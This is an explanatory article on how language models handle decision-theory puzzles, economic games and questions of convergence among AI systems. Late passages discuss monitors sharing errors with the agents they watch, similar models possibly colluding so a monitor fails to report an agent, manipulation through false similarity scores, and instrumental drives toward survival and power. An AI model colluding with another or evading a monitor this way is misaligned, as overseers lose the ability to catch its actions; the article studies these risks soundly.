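Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, a person chooses as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure everywhere it is run. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor must have worked out what this procedure would do to make its forecast. If the procedure outputs "take one box", it does so in the predictor's model as well as in the person's head, so FDT also recommends one-boxing.

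*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) notes that Nozick found two seemingly valid ways to reason about Newcomb's problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes them as a clash between dominance, which favours the option that is better whatever the boxes contain, and maximising expected utility. But causal decision theory (CDT) also maximises expected utility, using probabilities that ignore what the choice reveals about the prediction.

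### A copy and a gene

The prisoner's dilemma against a copy raises the same question without a predictor. Two copies of an agent each choose to cooperate or defect, and neither can see or affect the other's choice. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. With the other's choice held fixed, defecting always earns one more point, so CDT recommends it. If the copies are certain to choose alike, the only possible results are 1 point each or 0 points each, and both EDT and FDT recommend cooperating.

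Language models choose partly at random, so two copies with the same prompt may act differently. With these payoffs, evidential decision theory (EDT) then recommends cooperating only if the copy is over 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate when the model cooperates than when the model defects.

Suppose a model considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely for how often it cooperates. This is the Beta(1, 1) prior from the coin example, so after cooperating once, the model should put its copy's chance of cooperating at 2/3, and after defecting once, at 1/3. Cooperating then has an expected value of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point, and defecting has an expected value of 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, so EDT recommends defecting, even against a copy.

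The smoking lesion problem separates EDT from FDT. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. As a result, 30% of smokers get cancer and only 5% of non-smokers do. If someone values smoking at 10 and cancer at −1,000, a simple version of EDT gives smoking a value of 10 − 300 = −290 and abstaining a value of −50, so it recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking, because abstaining doesn't remove the gene. FDT agrees, because the gene doesn't implement the person's decision procedure.

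| Case | CDT | Simple EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy sure to choose alike | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |

Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence. If the gene works by causing a craving, people can notice the craving before they decide. Once they have noticed it, their choice is no further evidence about the gene, so EDT also recommends smoking. An agent that one-boxes and smokes could therefore be following FDT or a careful version of EDT, but not CDT.

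### A benchmark for decision theory

DTBench, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is the main test of how language models reason about such cases. According to Epoch AI, which tracks models' scores on it, the test has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them original and written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test capability, such as working out what CDT would recommend in a given situation, and have agreed answers. A second expert checked every answer, and random guessing would score 40%. The other 130 questions ask about attitudes, such as whether the model itself would one-box, and have no agreed answer.

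The two sets let researchers separate understanding a theory from favouring it, since a model could know exactly what EDT recommends and still reject it. By August 2026 the first set had become easy for the strongest models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the capability questions right, so any further improvement in this kind of reasoning will hardly show up in the scores.

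Some attitude questions don't reliably measure whether a model favours CDT or EDT. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program its user has written will train an agent to act more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn the user. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" in all four attempts. "No" counts as the CDT answer, but a model could favour EDT and still think that the user doesn't need a warning.

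Cooper, the expert who checked the questions, set such cases aside in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026). That left 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. On 13 of these, EDT and FDT recommend the same answer, so FDT doesn't explain those departures either. One of the 13 was a disguised version of the smoking lesion. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining, although by Cooper's analysis both theories recommend the equivalent of smoking.

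### The trend from 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors reported that models that scored higher on the capability questions gave more EDT-like answers to the attitude questions, as did models that scored higher on general tests. The benchmark's makers have since repeated the analysis with 2026 models.

| Models | Correlation between decision-theory capability and EDT-like attitudes |
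|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.97 |
| OpenAI | 0.55 |
| All developers | 0.80 |
| All except Anthropic | 0.78 |

The trend therefore extends beyond Anthropic's models, though the correlation is stronger among them. With a straight-line fit, capability would account for 94% of the variation in attitudes among Anthropic's models and 30% among OpenAI's. A separate ranking of general capability gave similar results, with correlations of 0.95 for Anthropic and 0.44 for OpenAI. Anthropic now includes a decision theory evaluation in its published assessments of new models and has found the same relationship.

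Among Anthropic's flagship models, attitudes correlated as strongly with release date as with capability (0.97 for both). Anything that changed steadily from one model to the next would fit the data equally well, including the training text, the post-training methods and the values Anthropic tries to instil.

"EDT-like" is also a loose label, because EDT and FDT recommend the same answer to most DTBench questions. When researchers ask models which theory they prefer, the models usually name FDT or its close relative, updateless decision theory. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 attempts. The trend is better described as a move away from CDT than as a move towards EDT.

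### Seven models and three puzzles

In early 2026, one researcher put Newcomb's problem and two other puzzles to seven Chinese and American chatbots: Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. All seven one-boxed. On the smoking lesion, Qwen3-Max declined to give a "personal" answer, and the other six chose to smoke, all but Kimi with high confidence. CDT doesn't fit these answers because it recommends two-boxing, and simple EDT doesn't fit because it recommends not smoking. FDT fits both answers, but so does EDT with the tickle defence.

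The third puzzle, Sleeping Beauty, is about probability. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of the first awakening. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

"Halfers" answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty knew all along that she would wake up. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because 100 runs of the experiment would produce about 50 awakenings after heads and 100 after tails, so about a third of awakenings would follow heads. All seven models were thirders, and they tended to be more confident about this than about Newcomb's problem. But Claude sometimes moved to a version of the halfer position, with 55% confidence, after reading and discussing a series of essays that argued for it.

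The researcher also changed the amount in the opaque box from 1 million dollars to 1,001. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing, although Gemini became much less confident. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is now worth 0.99 × 1,001 = 991 dollars, and two-boxing is worth 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001 = 1,010. EDT and FDT therefore recommend two-boxing, as CDT always did, unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. This suggests that the models that kept one-boxing were not doing so on principle, and that the two that switched had not just been attracted by the million.

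DeepSeek made this calculation and switched to two boxes. Grok got almost the same figures but still took one box, which none of the three theories supports at that level of predictor accuracy. Claude in effect assumed that the predictor was never wrong, compared 1,001 dollars with 1,000, and still took one box, which is consistent with EDT and FDT. The models had therefore reached their unanimous answer to the original problem in different ways.

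This was an informal test with few answers per model, and the reported confidence varied with the wording. Opus 4.7's answer to the disguised smoking lesion is another reason for caution, because models have read many discussions of the famous version and may repeat its usual answer without applying the same reasoning to a case they don't recognise. But the two tests used different versions of Claude, so the contrast could also reflect a difference between the versions.

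### Why might capable models reject CDT?

One explanation is that weak models favour EDT as much as strong ones do but make more mistakes in applying it, and so one-box less often. Oesterheld and co-authors tested this by comparing questions about the same scenario. General capability still predicted EDT-like answers after they accounted for how well a model understood that scenario. Fewer mistakes therefore don't seem to explain the whole trend, and more capable models may favour different answers.

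That doesn't show those answers are correct. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, two-boxing was the most common choice, at about 39%, and specialists in decision theory were more likely to two-box than other philosophers. If careful reasoning alone led to one-boxing, we would expect the specialists to be more likely to one-box. A defender of the explanation can reply that the problem is more realistic for a language model, since developers can copy it, run it again and predict its outputs. But two-boxers usually accept that the prediction is accurate and argue that the choice still can't change what is in the box.

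A simpler explanation is that the models learned from the same online text. LessWrong is an internet forum whose users have long discussed AI and decision theory. In a 2013 survey of more than 1,000 of them, one-boxing on Newcomb's problem was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. The models' answers are much closer to this forum's views than to those of academic specialists. When someone put the problem to several models in June 2025, all of them one-boxed, and some called the predictor "Omega", as the forum's users do. This vocabulary is good evidence that they learned from such discussions, but weaker evidence that the discussions caused their choice, because a model can learn an argument without accepting it.

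This explanation also has to account for the trend with capability. Newer models may have been trained on more of this text, or stronger ones may retain more of it. Researchers could test this by removing the relevant discussions from the pretraining data of some models and not others, but nobody has reported such an experiment.

Distillation could spread a leaning from one developer's models to other developers' models. If Claude favours one-boxing and other developers train on Claude's answers, their models will probably favour it too. The correlation of 0.78 without Anthropic's models doesn't rule this out, because the remaining models might have learned from Claude. But it doesn't support the explanation either. Distillation also can't explain where Claude's leaning came from.

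Models may also tailor their answers to what people expect. In a separate test of philosophical views, Claude Fable 5 two-boxed by default. It one-boxed when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position, so its default answer was at least partly deference to experts. The second answer could also be deference, if the model inferred which view its developer wanted it to hold. This test can't distinguish that from a considered opinion.

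In the other experiment, Fable 5 named FDT as its favourite theory every time, yet by default it took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which FDT rejects. So a model's favourite theory can be a poor guide to its answers on particular cases, even when it only has to say what it would choose.

The four explanations are compatible. A model could learn the arguments from a forum and become better at applying them as it grows, and its answers could then be used to train other models. The most direct evidence is for text, which the models' vocabulary supports, and for deference, which the effect of the changed prompt supports. The evidence for better reasoning is mostly the correlation, which the other explanations might also account for.

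### Training a model to defect against itself

An experiment from August 2026 shows that training can reverse the trend. Researchers gave Kimi K2.6 32 prompts, each describing a one-round prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the model with the same prompt. None of the prompts contained words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "decision theory". In one prompt, two market stalls selling the same goods choose whether to hold their price or cut it. The researchers trained the model for 70 steps with reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

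At each step, Kimi made 16 attempts at each prompt. An attempt's grade was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. Training then made attempts with grades above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose 12 attempts cooperate and 4 defect, with the payoffs given earlier. The grades follow in four steps.

1. Each cooperator faces 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors. It earns (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 15 = 0.47 points on average.
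2. Each defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 other defectors. It earns (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.60 points.
3. The group's average is (12 × 0.47 + 4 × 1.60) / 16 = 0.75 points.
4. The cooperators are 0.28 below the average and the defectors are 0.85 above it, so training makes defection more likely.

The same thing happens with any mixture of the two.

| Attempts that cooperate | Cooperator's grade | Defector's grade | Group average |
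|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.00 | none | 1.00 |
| 12 of 16 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 of 16 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 of 16 | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Defectors always do better than cooperators in the same group, but the group's average falls as defection spreads. Training doesn't correct this because it subtracts the average at every step, which removes the loss that all the attempts share. Each grade measures what one attempt gains while the others stay as they are, which is also how CDT evaluates an act. A group in which everyone cooperates gives no signal, since every grade equals the average, but a single defection is enough for defection to start spreading again.

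In some of the prompts, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points instead of 2. This made defection even more rewarding within the group, and a mixture of cooperation and defection earned more points on average than full cooperation.

Kimi's written reasoning changed along with its choices. In an early attempt at the market-stall prompt, it wrote that slashing the price was better whatever the other stall did, then added that an identical model would reach the same conclusion, and held the price. By the last step, it still wrote that the other stall was a copy, but added that its choice couldn't influence one made at the same time, and slashed the price.

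When the researchers then asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before training. On the attitude questions of DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Only 3 of the 24 concerned a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Another 7 involved a predictor, as in Newcomb's problem, so the effect had spread to cases unlike those in training. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, which suggests it hadn't merely forgotten what the theories recommend.

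The change depended on whether the question mentioned the forum LessWrong. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy, Kimi never answered "yes" before training, but did so in 18 of 20 attempts afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered "no" in all 20 attempts, both before and after training.

Kimi may have learned CDT, or it may only have learned to defect. Defecting against a copy that chooses partly at random can be right under EDT too, as the example with an unknown rate of cooperation shows. Kimi may also have started to name CDT because its training text associates that theory with defection. The spread to problems with predictors suggests a broader change, but one training run on one model isn't enough to determine how deep the change is.

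Theory gives some reason to expect similar effects elsewhere. James Bell and co-authors studied value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings, in settings where the reward also depends on the learner's general policy. They proved in 2021 that if such learners explore enough, they can converge only to the kind of policy that CDT recommends. But language models learn differently, and commercial training is unlikely to contain so many plain prisoner's dilemmas. Developers who noticed a drift towards CDT might also be able to train it away. The stronger models released so far have moved away from CDT, so if their training contains pressure towards it, something else has outweighed that pressure.

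### Alike in competition, different in cooperation

Economic games show what models do when their choices earn points. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. The models played against other models and against simple programs such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

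| Measure (0 to 1) | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Coordination | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Strategic depth | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Trust | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Cooperation | 0.015 | 0.715 |

The models were most alike in games of competition and coordination, and differed most in cooperation and trust. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%, whereas people cooperate in about 37% of one-round prisoner's dilemmas. Affonso calls the gap between the two models a 48-fold divergence, but that ratio is so large mainly because the lower rate is close to zero. Percentage points give a fairer comparison. The gap is 70 points for cooperation, 23 for coordination and 36 for strategic depth, so the models also differed noticeably in some of the skills on which they supposedly converge.

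Many competitive games have a best strategy that players can find by reasoning alone. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding what the item is worth to you is therefore best whatever the others do, and any model that understands the rules can work this out. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, the best strategy depends on the opponent, so two equally capable models can reasonably play it differently.

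The cooperation rates come from two experimental designs. Nine leading models, including Opus 4.6, played only against fixed programs, usually once per combination of game and opponent. The other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played against one another and themselves. A model that answers defection with defection will cooperate less if it meets more defectors, so rates from the two designs aren't strictly comparable. How a model responds to its opponent's previous move is a better basis for comparison.

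| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Cooperates in the tenth and last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | below 2.7% |

Opus 4.6 nearly always returned cooperation, while GPT-5 Nano almost never did. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), which matches no standard strategy.

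Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 look similar for most of the game but differ in the tenth and last round. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so a player who cares only about points should defect. Both players can foresee this, which removes the reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the first round. Economists call this reasoning backward induction. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in over half of its choices through round nine but never in round ten. Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round in more than half of its games, whereas people do so 10–20% of the time. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may simply not apply backward induction.

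### Developers and generations

Affonso found that knowing which developer made a model was a better predictor of how often it cooperated than knowing its size, reasoning ability or generation. The four leading Anthropic models all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. Affonso suggests that models learn logic and mathematics from similar pretraining data, while their social behavior comes from each developer's own post-training. This is plausible, but the study compared finished models without varying their training, so it can't establish the cause.

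Other developers' models varied much more. OpenAI's ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%, and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. Affonso also compared the models' written reasoning and found that it differed more between developers than among models from the same developer. That gap disappeared without Anthropic's models.

Rates of cooperation also moved in opposite directions across successive OpenAI and Google models. They fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash models they rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 28.5% in version 2.5 and 56.8% in version 3. All six models were tested in the same design, so a change of opponents doesn't explain these trends. Both companies' models became more capable over this period, so capability alone doesn't determine how much a model cooperates.

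### Sharing money

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. People offer about 40% on average. In Affonso's study, the Anthropic models offered 40–50%, and OpenAI's newest models offered less.

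A generous offer in this game may be only prudent, since it lowers the risk of rejection. The dictator game, which Affonso included among the 38 games, removes that motive because the second player has to accept whatever the first one gives. Earlier studies by Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker, which Affonso cites, found that language models cooperate more and offer more than they would if they cared only about their own payoff. This extra generosity resembles human behaviour and may well come from text that people wrote.

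In bargaining games between models, the share a model demanded was unrelated to how often it cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. A label such as "cooperative" therefore covers several habits that can vary separately.

### What play reveals about a decision rule

None of these rates shows whether a model follows CDT, EDT or FDT. In a repeated game, a CDT agent can cooperate because its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate later. In a single round against a stranger whose choice is unrelated to its own, an FDT agent that cares only about its own points will defect. An agent following any of the three rules will cooperate if it values the other player's points enough, which could explain why Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round.

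The theories recommend different choices only when a model has reason to think that the other player's choice is linked to its own. Affonso's prompts described the opponent just as "another player", even when a model was playing against itself, so an FDT supporter and a CDT supporter could play all 38 of these games identically. Two models that both endorse FDT could still choose differently in every game where their preferences differ. Neither a model's favourite theory nor its record against strangers shows whether it would cooperate when both models know they are similar.

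## What would convergence or divergence let us predict about advanced AI?

Capable systems could share beliefs, errors or decision rules, and each kind of agreement would support different predictions. None of them would show what a system's goals are.

### Shared beliefs, open aims

If the beliefs of advanced systems converge on the truth, we could predict what a system believes without examining it, as long as we knew the answer ourselves. Where the system knows more than we do, we could predict only that it will be right. For example, someone who can't factor a 300-digit number can expect a good enough system to find the factors, but can't say what they will be.

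Knowing a system's beliefs doesn't tell us its aims. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent system could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as an intelligent agent that badly wants to be stupid, which may not stay intelligent for long.

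Moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, can object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these facts and act on them. Bostrom replies that beliefs may not motivate anyone without a desire, as David Hume thought. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent could have stronger desires that override them, or could plan superbly but lack the ability to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. This may be irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner who schedules his painful operations for Tuesdays.

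The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show that the aims of real systems will vary widely. *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends a more practical version of it, that people who can build human-level AI can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. But developers may use only a small part of that range. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar fitted utilities, which is compatible with the thesis if similar training produced the similarity. Predictions about aims then have to rest on what developers do rather than on how intelligent their systems are.

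### Common means to different ends

Bostrom argues that we can predict some of an agent's intermediate goals without knowing its final ones. Some things help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, and his examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An agent that calculates digits of π and one that makes paperclips could both use more energy and more computers. Bostrom adds that this doesn't make an agent's actions easy to predict, because the agent may pursue these intermediate goals in ways we haven't thought of.

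Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument for catastrophic risk needs a much stronger claim than that power is useful for many goals. It needs agents to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Power could be useful to agents that don't pursue it, and agents could pursue it without going that far. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

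Defenders of the argument reply that an AI system might lack such competing values because its developers rewarded the wrong thing or because it learned the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad answers that such examples often involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused. Its refusal is weak evidence of how an agent would act, since a model's stated preferences don't always predict what it pursues elsewhere. But Thorstad is right that we can't tell how far an agent will go to get power just from the fact that power is useful.

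*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) studies what the thesis predicts about an agent that maximises expected utility and whose final goals we know nothing about. Suppose, for example, that four outcomes are possible, A, B, C and D, and each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite.

| The agent chooses between | What we can predict |
|---|---|
| Keeping all four open, or only A | All four is at least as good, whatever the agent wants |
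| Keeping A and B open, or only C | A and B is better with probability 2/3 |
| Keeping A and B open, or C and D | Nothing: the odds are even |

Tarsney proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank all of an agent's options, so the instrumental convergence thesis, though partly true, may predict little. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, because such power would keep nearly every outcome open. The probabilities in the table also assume we don't know which outcome the agent wants. If training makes an agent much more likely to want C, it will probably choose C over keeping A and B open.

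Another objection is that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues for this on the grounds that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to it. That may be right, but an agent that ranks possible futures by its present goal will still tend to prefer those in which it keeps that goal, because it will then go on working towards it.

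### Three models for the price of 1.2

If models make the same errors, asking several of them adds little. Suppose *n* models estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is *n*σ² for the models themselves plus *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ² for the pairs, counting each pair in both orders. Averaging divides the sum by *n*, and therefore its variance by *n*²:

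variance of the average = σ² [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

With independent errors, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/*n*, so averaging *n* correlated models reduces the variance as much as averaging *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent ones. For the three models that Spiro tested, with an average ρ of 0.77, the equivalent number is 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Adding more models with the same correlation would hardly help, because this number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.3.

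This calculation includes the unpredictability of the events themselves. In the earlier example, two forecasters shared only the outcome and ρ was 0.95. Three such forecasters would be equivalent to only 1.03 independent ones, even though averaging their forecasts would remove two-thirds of the variance from their own misjudgements. The models in Spiro's study could probably have avoided some of their error, because the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models, although the community could update its forecasts as news arrived.

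Shared errors can matter even more when one model monitors another. Suppose an agent and its monitor each fail to recognise 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, both miss 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, which Hossain and colleagues measured among leading models on one test, both miss about 6% (0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9). The monitor may also judge the agent too leniently, since models tend to favour answers from models that make similar mistakes. But shared errors also make testing more efficient, because a weakness found in one leading model is worth looking for in the others.

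### Do models cooperate with models like themselves?

Systems with the same decision rule might coordinate without communicating, if each treats its own choice as evidence about what the other will do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with nine language models. Each model read a statement of how similar it and the other player were, from 0% to 100%, then played a one-round prisoner's dilemma. The study collected ten answers for each setting.

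| Model | Cooperation as stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From never at 0% to always at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% cooperation when similarity is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout, with a slow rise |

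When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. In their written reasoning, many models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence, as causal decision theory does.

Kundu and colleagues propose a theory that fits much of this behaviour. Let *b* be the probability that, if one player changes its plan, the other makes the same change. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. If both plan to cooperate, a player that switches to defection expects 2(1 − *b*) points, which is less than 1 when *b* is above 1/2. If both plan to defect, a player that switches to cooperation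 expects 2*b* − 1 points, which is more than 0 when *b* is above 1/2. Cooperation is therefore the only stable plan when *b* is above 1/2, although a follower of CDT would reject this reasoning.

The theory requires *b* to describe how the other player will choose in this game, but many of the models responded to scores that did not. Gemini and Claude still responded to the score when told that it came from random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified such scores as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%. Anyone who can give a model a false similarity score may therefore be able to manipulate it.

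Five of the models also played each other using real similarity scores. When the scores were based on agreement about moral dilemmas or personality questions, the models achieved about 72% of the gain from full cooperation. They defected almost every time when the scores were based on agreement in a very hard exam. When models judged their own similarity from each other's answers and explanations, they often gave high scores even where their exam answers differed widely.

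Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could collude against users or third parties. For example, a monitor might not report an agent because it expects the same leniency in return. The experiment didn't test such a case, and the nine models differed too much for anyone to assume yet that capable models will cooperate in this way. Developers may also be able to train away the tendency to cooperate, as researchers did when they trained Kimi to defect against copies of itself.

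### If systems stay different

Where systems diverge, a result for one model doesn't carry over to another. For example, someone who had tested only DeepSeek on the similarity scores would have been completely wrong about GPT 5.4 mini.

Testing takes more work if models differ unpredictably. If a model passes 300 randomly chosen test cases without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such cases, because a model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only 5% of the time. The tester would then need another 300 cases for each new model, and perhaps for each new version after post-training. A model may also pass a case once and fail it on the next attempt. But divergence helps oversight, because a monitor is more likely to catch an agent's mistakes if the two have different weaknesses.

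### A few numbers predict most test scores

Benchmark scores are much easier to predict from one model to another. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of 77 pretrained models with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component, a kind of general capability, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. The paper also predicted GPT-4's scores on tests of agents from its scores on simpler tests and the results of weaker models. It registered other predictions in advance, which held up for models released later, such as Llama 3.1 405B.

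Later analyses also found one dominant factor, but how much variation it explains depends on the models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that it explained 75% of the variation among 156 models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it explained about half of the variation.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. When they hid half of each model's known scores, a method based on two factors predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points out of 100. They also predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using only data on earlier models and five of each new model's own scores. The median error was 4.8 points, though this counts the five known scores as perfect predictions.

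Scores on some specialised tests are harder to predict. With a similar method, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found typical errors of 22 points on ResearchCodeBench, 20 on FinanceAgent and 17 on LAB-Bench. A predicted score also doesn't show how a model will answer individual questions.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark tables, but we should expect a skill that no developer has trained to improve only in the deep world. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second component, on which older Claude models stood out as strong on agentic tasks but weaker on vision and advanced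 mathematics.

Model size may also explain part of the general factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for the number of parameters. A statistical model that separated size from capabilities predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than Ruan and colleagues' method.

### Why trends break

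A trend across existing models reflects how developers have trained them so far. Suppose each new model from one company is both larger and trained on more examples of cooperation. Cooperation will then rise with capability, and a straight line will fit the data well. If the company next trains a larger model to win at competitive trading, capability may keep rising while cooperation falls. We could not have predicted this from the earlier data, because size and training had always changed together.

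*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a possible break of this kind. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later figure is based on just four models, so it may be noise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos included 51 reasoning models and still found that two factors worked best. The overlap between language and vision models is a clearer case. Koepke and colleagues fitted a trend to older language models, and it failed for newer ones on reasoning benchmarks.

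Predictions will probably fail first for traits that developers can change without making a model worse at its work. A model can write equally good software whether it favours CDT or FDT, and whether or not it cooperates in the last round of a game. The Kimi experiment showed that a short training run can change such a leaning. Post-training can also easily damage calibration.

Predictions about shared errors may last longer, but they too could fail when models become much stronger. The leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study shared many errors with one another and very few with weaker models. A much stronger future model might likewise share few errors with today's leading models, in which case their shared weaknesses would be of little use in predicting its weaknesses.

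The most durable predictions concern what a task requires. The world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't depend on how an agent was trained, so it would still apply under new training methods. If an agent can reliably plan long delivery routes under fixed conditions, it must have learned roughly how often the roads on those routes are blocked, regardless of who built it or how it would behave without an assigned destination.
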